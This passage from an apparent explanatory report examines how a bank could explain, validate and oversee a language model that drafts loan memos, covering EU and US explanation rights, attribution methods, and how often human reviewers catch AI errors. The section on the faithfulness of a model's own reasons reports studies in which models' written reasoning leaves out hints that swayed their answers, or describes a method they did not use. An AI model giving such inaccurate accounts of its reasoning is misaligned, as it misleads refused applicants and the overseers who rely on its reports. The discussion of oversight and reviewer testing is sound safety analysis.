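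The GDPR protects individuals, so the baker can use this right if she trades under her own name. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but an officer's signature may not be enough to exempt a decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a score as an automated decision where the lender relied heavily on it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's article on automated decisions, so the right's scope may change.

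The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that significantly affects her if the organisation based it on the output of a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' credit. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

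It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so a bank could argue that no such system counts as high-risk before then. The amending law, available on EUR-Lex, also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. A bank that later switched to a new base model would probably lose this exemption.

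### Four explanations for one baker

Suppose the bank refuses the baker and has four candidate explanations to choose from.

| Explanation | Names a fact about her? | Faithful to the computation? | Discloses other customers' data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential past files | No | Uncertain | Yes |
| Circuit | Sometimes | Partly | Not in the graph itself |
| Ranking of input factors | Yes | Yes, if the bank tests it on the system that decided | No |
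| Model's own account | Yes | Often not | Only if the model repeats a memorised file |

The list of influential files might begin with a ski shop refused in 2019 and an ice-cream stand refused in 2021. To turn this into a reason, someone has to work out what the bakery has in common with them, and the thirty memos about seasonal firms showed that the answer may be ambiguous. Showing the baker the list could also reveal other applicants' refusals, and removing the names would not help much in a town with one ski shop. If the bank told the baker only that it had refused similar firms before, it would be describing its past practice, which is uncomfortably close to citing internal policy. The list could still be useful to a regulator or court that is allowed to see it.

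Circuit tracing may link the refusal to a feature for seasonal trade, but it has worked on only about a quarter of prompts, so most refused applicants would get no explanation. The graph would also be a poor explanation to send to a customer, given the European judges' objections to step-by-step accounts. Its labels might raise a privacy problem if researchers chose them by reading the loan files that activated each feature.

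Ranking the input factors is much closer to what lawmakers intended. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender using a scorecard may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark. Suppose applicants just above the pass mark average 22 points for years in business, 36 for late payments and 26 for the ratio of earnings to loan payments. The bakery has 20 points for each, so it falls short by 2, 16 and 6. The notice should give late payments as the first reason and the ratio as the second. It can't list seasonal revenue, because the scorecard doesn't use it.

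For the language model, the bank can edit one fact at a time and rerun the whole system, including the prompt and any retrieved documents. Because the output can vary, the bank needs to run each version several times. The results below are invented.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 18 |
| Open all year | 6 |
| Six months' running costs in cash | 13 |
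| No late payments | 16 |

Chance would almost never produce the difference between 18 and 6, so the bank can give the winter closure as a principal reason. The other two differences could easily be chance, and the bank would need more runs before naming cash reserves or ruling them out. At 80 runs for each of its 2,500 refusals a year, the bank would need 200,000 runs a year. MAGIC would need at least 75,000 hours of computing for the same refusals.

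The edits have to be consistent with the rest of the application. If the bank changes "closed from January to March" to "open all year" but leaves three months without sales in the accounts, the contradiction may affect the model's output. Two facts can also matter only in combination, so the bank should try changing them together. If a different postcode turns the refusal into an approval, the bank can't leave the postcode off the notice. The test won't show the steps inside the model, but neither the American nor the European duty requires the bank to give them.

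### How faithful a model's own reasons are

The model's remark that "seasonal revenue makes repayment uncertain" is the most convenient explanation because it is already written, but it may be false. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models explain other credit models' decisions. They trained two scoring models on 70% of 39,239 LendingClub loans, using 24 input factors. One used logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much like a scorecard, and the other used boosted trees. They then asked three language models to rank the factors behind individual predictions.

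When the researchers supplied the correct ranking, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months". On a real notice, that error would be a false statement about why the bank refused someone. The test covered only lists of factor names, so it doesn't show how accurate a letter in full sentences would be.

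The language models did far worse when they were given only the application, the predicted probability and the loan's outcome. The table shows what share of the true top four factors they named on average, with no examples and with two worked examples. Picking four factors at random would score 16.7%.

| Language model | Logistic regression: none, then two | Boosted trees: none, then two |
|---|---|---|
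| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9%, 51.5% | 21.4%, 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4%, 41.5% | 23.3%, 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7%, 18.2% | 10.2%, 20.4% |

Half the scores without examples were below chance. Geng and colleagues think the language models relied on general ideas about credit risk, which would produce sensible reasons that had little to do with the scoring model. Stronger language models might do better, but they would still be guessing because they hadn't seen the scoring model's weights.

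A model that explains its own decision performed the computation itself, but its explanation can still be inaccurate. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, although their circuit tracing showed that it had combined an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't necessarily mention such influences more often.

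A postcode could act like one of those hints and sway the recommendation while the memo discusses seasonal revenue. If the model writes its reasons before its recommendation, the reasons may well influence the recommendation, but they can still leave out something that mattered more. The bank can test whether the stated reasons affected the decisions by taking 200 refusals, editing the fact each memo gives as its main reason, and counting how often the refusal becomes clearly less likely. It shouldn't copy the model's reasons into a notice until it has that figure.

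### Letting a simpler model decide

The bank could avoid most of these problems by not using the language model to make the decision. A scorecard or boosted-tree model would decide, ordinary code would select the principal reasons, and the language model would only put them into a letter. Geng and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour. Code could also check that every factor in the letter matches the supplied list, which would catch "months" written in place of "years". American notices can be brief enough for fixed wording, so the language model would be most useful in Europe, where the explanation must be intelligible as well as accurate.

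One drawback of choosing a scorer simple enough to read is lower accuracy. Geng and colleagues report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap at any cutoff between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers that a model would reject. It was 28.8 percentage points for logistic regression and 40.4 for boosted trees. Among 1,000 applicants like those in the data, about 140 would default. If both models reached their largest gap at a cutoff that rejected a third of good borrowers, logistic regression would reject 87 of the defaulters and boosted trees 103. At the $40,000 loss per default in the bakery example, the 16 additional defaulters approved under logistic regression would cost the bank $640,000.

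The bank could avoid that loss by using boosted trees and accepting SHAP's less exact explanations. On structured data, the bank might lose nothing by taking the decision away from the language model, as the research that Tripathy and Buckmann cite suggests. The greater loss is probably soft information. If the baker's covering letter mentions a contract to supply a hotel all winter, the scorecard has no row for it. The language model could record the contract in a yes-or-no field for an officer to confirm, but the bank would need several years of repayment records to decide how many points to give it.

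The language model can still influence the decision through the officer. If the bakery passes the scorecard but an officer refuses it after reading the model's slanted summary, the CFPB's commentary requires reasons from the officer's review, not the scorecard. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the review. The bank would have to record which facts the officer relied on and check them against the application.

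## A worked approval: which gaps stop deployment

A gap in the evidence about the loan-memo system should block approval only if three conditions hold:

1. The missing evidence matters for this use, meaning that a bad result would change the bank's decision.
2. No other evidence answers the same question.
3. No compensating control (a limit, human check or fallback) contains the harm while the question stays open.

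For example, the bank doesn't know which web pages its base model learned about seasonal trade from. This gap matters because the model may treat seasonal firms unfairly. But the bank can measure that treatment with paired applications, so the second condition isn't met and the gap doesn't block approval.

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies reason similarly about ordinary models. If a bank has to use one before validation is complete, they suggest explaining its limitations to the people concerned, and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Payzun and colleagues describe a package of evidence that can lead to approval, conditional approval or rejection. A bank could expect at most conditional approval for the loan-memo system.

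### Is the test too lenient or too strict?

A bank could use controls as an excuse to approve anything by writing "an officer reviews the draft" beside every gap. A control should therefore count only if the bank has measured how well it works and it addresses the harm in question. A limit on loan size reduces the loss from a bad approval but doesn't help a baker whom the bank wrongly refuses. If one officer is the control for four gaps, that officer's carelessness reopens all four, so the bank has to add up the harm across the whole file. No control can replace a legal duty, such as giving a refused applicant the true reasons.

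Complex models can still pass, because the test doesn't require a complete explanation. It is strict only where a fault could do serious harm without anyone noticing. A boosted-tree model can pass because validators can use thousands of repayment records to answer questions that theory leaves open. A fraud filter built on the same language model as the loan-memo system might also pass with less evidence, because its mistakes are noticed quickly and a customer can phone to release a payment.

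### How often reviewers catch a model's mistakes

The main control in this file is the officer who reads each draft, and reviewers' success varies widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), an audit of 50 drafts found one invented item, which five of six physicians removed and the least experienced left in. One error can't establish a rate, but less experienced reviewers also did worse in a larger experiment. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the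 least.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies the task most like a loan officer's. In it, 66 law students checked debt-collection cases in which a creditor sought a default judgment. Some had an AI assistant that marked whether each legal requirement was satisfied and quoted the relevant passages from the file. These students' accuracy was about 5.3 percentage points higher, and they took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided.

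The students also had good working conditions, with 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Staff at the Los Angeles court that handled these cases spend about four minutes on each. In a random sample of 92 past requests, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, and the court had rejected none of the six on those grounds. A bank that tests its officers when they have plenty of time may therefore learn little about how they work when they are busy at the end of a quarter.

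Experts may do better on familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance on AI was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate was higher when the advice was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

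The best evidence on lending concerns discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals to choose between pairs of applicants. One AI took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers warned participants that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed it as readily as an AI that ignored both traits. They also overruled the fairer AI partly to suit their own preferences. So an officer who changes many drafts may not be improving them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the case where a lender turns a model's favourable recommendation into a refusal.

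Some mistakes are hard to find by reading the draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal drafting, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. If the draft leaves out the bakery's winter contract with a hotel, nothing in it will prompt the officer to look for one. The officer should therefore read the application and record a provisional view before opening the draft. The draft should also be easy to change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

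Showing officers the attribution results may be unwise. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations of a model's reasoning increased over-reliance, while evidence that users could check reduced it. A list of influential loan files might make a draft look well founded without helping the officer check it. Quoted lines from the bakery's accounts would be more useful.

The bank can work out how good its officers need to be. Let e be the share of drafts with the wrong recommendation, c the share of those that officers correct, and f the share of sound drafts that they spoil. For N applications,

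wrong decisions = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f]

Suppose 6% of drafts are wrong and the bank receives 5,000 applications a year.

| What officers do | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|
| Correct 80% of wrong drafts, spoil 1% of sound ones | 107 |
| Correct 30%, spoil 1% | 257 |
| Correct 30%, spoil 3% | 351 |
| Sign everything unread | 300 |

In the third row, the officers do more harm than good. To measure c, the bank could plant 100 wrong drafts in the officers' ordinary work and intercept them before any decision takes effect. If the bank needs officers to correct at least two-thirds of wrong drafts, they would have to correct at least 75 of the 100 to show this at the 5% significance level. Senior staff could estimate f by reviewing a sample of the drafts that officers changed.

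A second AI could check the drafts, but it also needs time to look things up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted financial briefs against company accounts. It caught about a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line, and needed nine lookups to cover every line.

### Conditions for a first year

Suppose the bank's officers catch 80 of the planted drafts and spoil 1% of sound ones. The bank then uses drafts for only 800 applications in the first year, chosen at random from those for $50,000 or less. Officers decide the rest without a draft. Any refused applicant can ask for a review by a second officer who hasn't seen the draft. The old scorecard still estimates the probability of default.

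At these rates, the 800 applications would produce about 17 wrong decisions. If the bank approves half of them and the default rate turns out to be 12% instead of the expected 4%, the extra loss is

400 × $50,000 × 40% × 8% = $640,000

With 2,500 loans of $100,000, the same mistake would cost $8 million. The random choice also helps the bank check refusals, which leave no repayment record. If at least 2,000 comparable applications go to officers without a draft, a difference of about 4 percentage points in the refusal rate would be distinguishable from chance. The bank would then know that the drafts were changing its decisions, but not which group had the right rate.

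### A rented model reached through an interface

In the first version, the bank puts its credit policy and the application into the prompt of a vendor's model. The model is not trained on the loan files, so the bank has nothing to run attribution on.

| Part of the file | Attribution | Mechanistic tools | Other evidence | Does the remaining gap block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and data | None | None | Vendor's documents; paired applications; comparison with other models | No, with officer review |
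| Outcomes | None | None | Recent matured loans; the first year's results | No, with the first-year limits |
| Monitoring | None | None | Repeated runs on fixed applications | Yes, unless the vendor keeps the version fixed |
| Independent challenge | None | None | Reviewer repeats the output tests and plants wrong drafts | No, if the reviewer can stop the system |
| Individual reasons | None | None | Officer's recorded reasons; edited applications | No, if officers decide for themselves |

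Two columns are empty, but four of the five gaps are tolerable. The monitoring gap is not, because every measurement in the file, including how well the officers catch mistakes, applies to one version of the model. If the vendor can replace that version without notice, rerunning the test will expose large changes but may miss a change that affects only applications unlike those in the test. A contract for a dated version removes the problem. Without one, the bank should reject the model even if it is the most accurate of the three.

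For the verdict on design and data, the bank needs to know how the model treats applicants. It can test that directly, even though it knows almost nothing about the vendor's training text. If the model gives different ratings to matched postcodes that differ in racial makeup, and the bank can't justify the difference, the bank has found a fault, and officer review doesn't justify accepting it.

### An open-weight model that the bank fine-tunes

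The second version was trained on 40,000 past loan files. The bank holds the weights, so it can run every kind of tool.

| Part of the file | Attribution | Mechanistic tools | Other evidence | Does the remaining gap block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and data | Leads to suspect loan files | Tests of whether a suspect concept affects the draft | Retraining; paired applications; repayment records | No, once the bank has dealt with the seasonal gap |
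| Outcomes | None | None | Loans held out of fine-tuning; the first year's results | No, with the first-year limits |
| Monitoring | None | Early warning of unfamiliar applications | Repeated runs; later repayments | No, if failed tests suspend the system |
| Independent challenge | Reviewer can recompute the ranking | Reviewer can repeat the interventions | Retraining with a threshold set beforehand | No, if the reviewer can stop the system |
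| Individual reasons | None that the bank can send | Occasional leads | Officer's recorded reasons; edited applications | No, if officers decide for themselves |

Monitoring no longer blocks deployment, because the bank controls when the weights change. The design row needs more work than before. In the invented retraining results, a seasonal gap of 10 percentage points remained even without the flagged refusals. The bank can use its repayment records to check whether past seasonal borrowers defaulted often enough to justify that gap. If they didn't, the bank could send seasonal firms to officers without a draft until it has fixed the model. These firms would lose only the benefit of the system, and an officer would still consider them.

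A keyword search might have found most of the flagged refusals anyway. Attribution would be more valuable for a fault that nobody can put into words, such as refusing certain firms for no reason the memos mention. The ranking might then be the bank's only lead. If it didn't help, the bank would still know about the fault from the paired applications and could exclude the affected firms.

### A model with open training data

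In the third version, the bank fine-tunes a model whose developer has also published the pretraining text and intermediate checkpoints.

| Part of the file | Attribution | Mechanistic tools | Other evidence | Does the remaining gap block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and data | Leads to loan files; word matches in the pretraining text | Tests of a concept at successive checkpoints | As for the open-weight model, plus direct reading of the pretraining text | No, once the bank has dealt with the seasonal gap |
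| Outcomes | Word search for hindsight about past borrowers | None | Old loans that pass the search; the first year's results | No, with the first-year limits |
| Monitoring | None | Early warning of unfamiliar applications | Repeated runs; later repayments | No, if failed tests suspend the system |
| Independent challenge | Reviewer can also check the pretraining searches | Reviewer can repeat tests at each checkpoint | Retraining with a threshold set beforehand | No, if the reviewer can stop the system |
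| Individual reasons | None that the bank can send | Occasional leads | Officer's recorded reasons; edited applications | No, if officers decide for themselves |

The open data do not change any verdict. They help most clearly when the bank tests the model on old loans, because it can search the pretraining text for borrowers' names and discard any loan whose outcome the model might have read about. A word search would still miss text that reveals how whole industries later fared.

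A model with this benefit may be less accurate. If 9% of its drafts were wrong instead of 6%, and the officers performed equally well, the first year would produce about 22 wrong decisions instead of 17. A bank might accept five more mistakes in exchange for a more thorough review, but the most transparent model is not necessarily the safest for applicants.

### When nobody reads the drafts

All these verdicts depend on officers doing their job. Besides consequences and reversibility, the OCC's risk factors include the transfer of agency (how much of the decision passes to the system) and the degree of human oversight. Morrison Foerster explains that, in the framework, a "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a "human on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

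If officers begin signing drafts unread, the bank has neither kind, although its records still show the first. The model then makes the decisions without anyone having chosen to let it. A refusal has the same consequence for the baker as before, but a wrong one now goes out as a letter, when an officer who read the draft could have corrected it in a minute. The bakery may close before anyone reconsiders.

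The table shows how the verdicts change for the open-weight model. The last column assumes the bank openly lets the model decide and has someone monitor it.

| Part of the file | Officers read the drafts | Officers sign unread | Model decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and data | Tolerable | Blocks for refusals | Blocks for refusals |
| Outcomes | Tolerable | Blocks for refusals | Blocks for refusals |
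| Monitoring | Tolerable | Blocks | Tolerable if failed tests suspend the system |
| Independent challenge | Tolerable | Tolerable if the reviewer can stop the system | Tolerable if the reviewer can stop the system |
| Individual reasons | Tolerable | Blocks | Tolerable only if the bank tests every refusal |

The gaps in design and data now stop deployment for refusals, because the officers were the control for rules that the tests had missed. The gap in outcomes also stops it. The loan limits still contain the losses from bad approvals, but nothing now contains the harm to firms that should have received a loan. An applicant can still ask for a second officer, but many won't.

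If officers sign drafts without reading them, both monitoring and the reasons given to applicants are worse than if the bank openly automated the decision. A low correction rate would normally suggest that the drafts are good, but here it means only that nobody is checking them. The bank would also send applicants reasons that an officer had supposedly considered, when the model had made the decision. If the bank admits that the model decides, it can at least edit and rerun each refused application to find the real reasons. Planting faulty drafts would expose officers who sign without reading, so the bank should keep doing this after approval and suspend the system if the officers' catch rate falls below the required level.

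*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) rates AI loan approval as high risk and gives the final decision to a loan officer or risk manager, who can also pause the system. By that standard, the bank shouldn't let the model decide any application alone. The blocking test would let the model approve loans of up to $50,000 if it passes every other application to an officer, because the bank can afford the losses from bad approvals and the model never refuses anyone. A person or a separate program should make the payment after a delay, since a mistaken approval would be harder to reverse if the model could also release the money.

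Even then, the bank would have to compare approval rates across areas and groups of applicants. Firms the model passes over would wait longer for an answer, and the officers deciding their cases might add their own biases.
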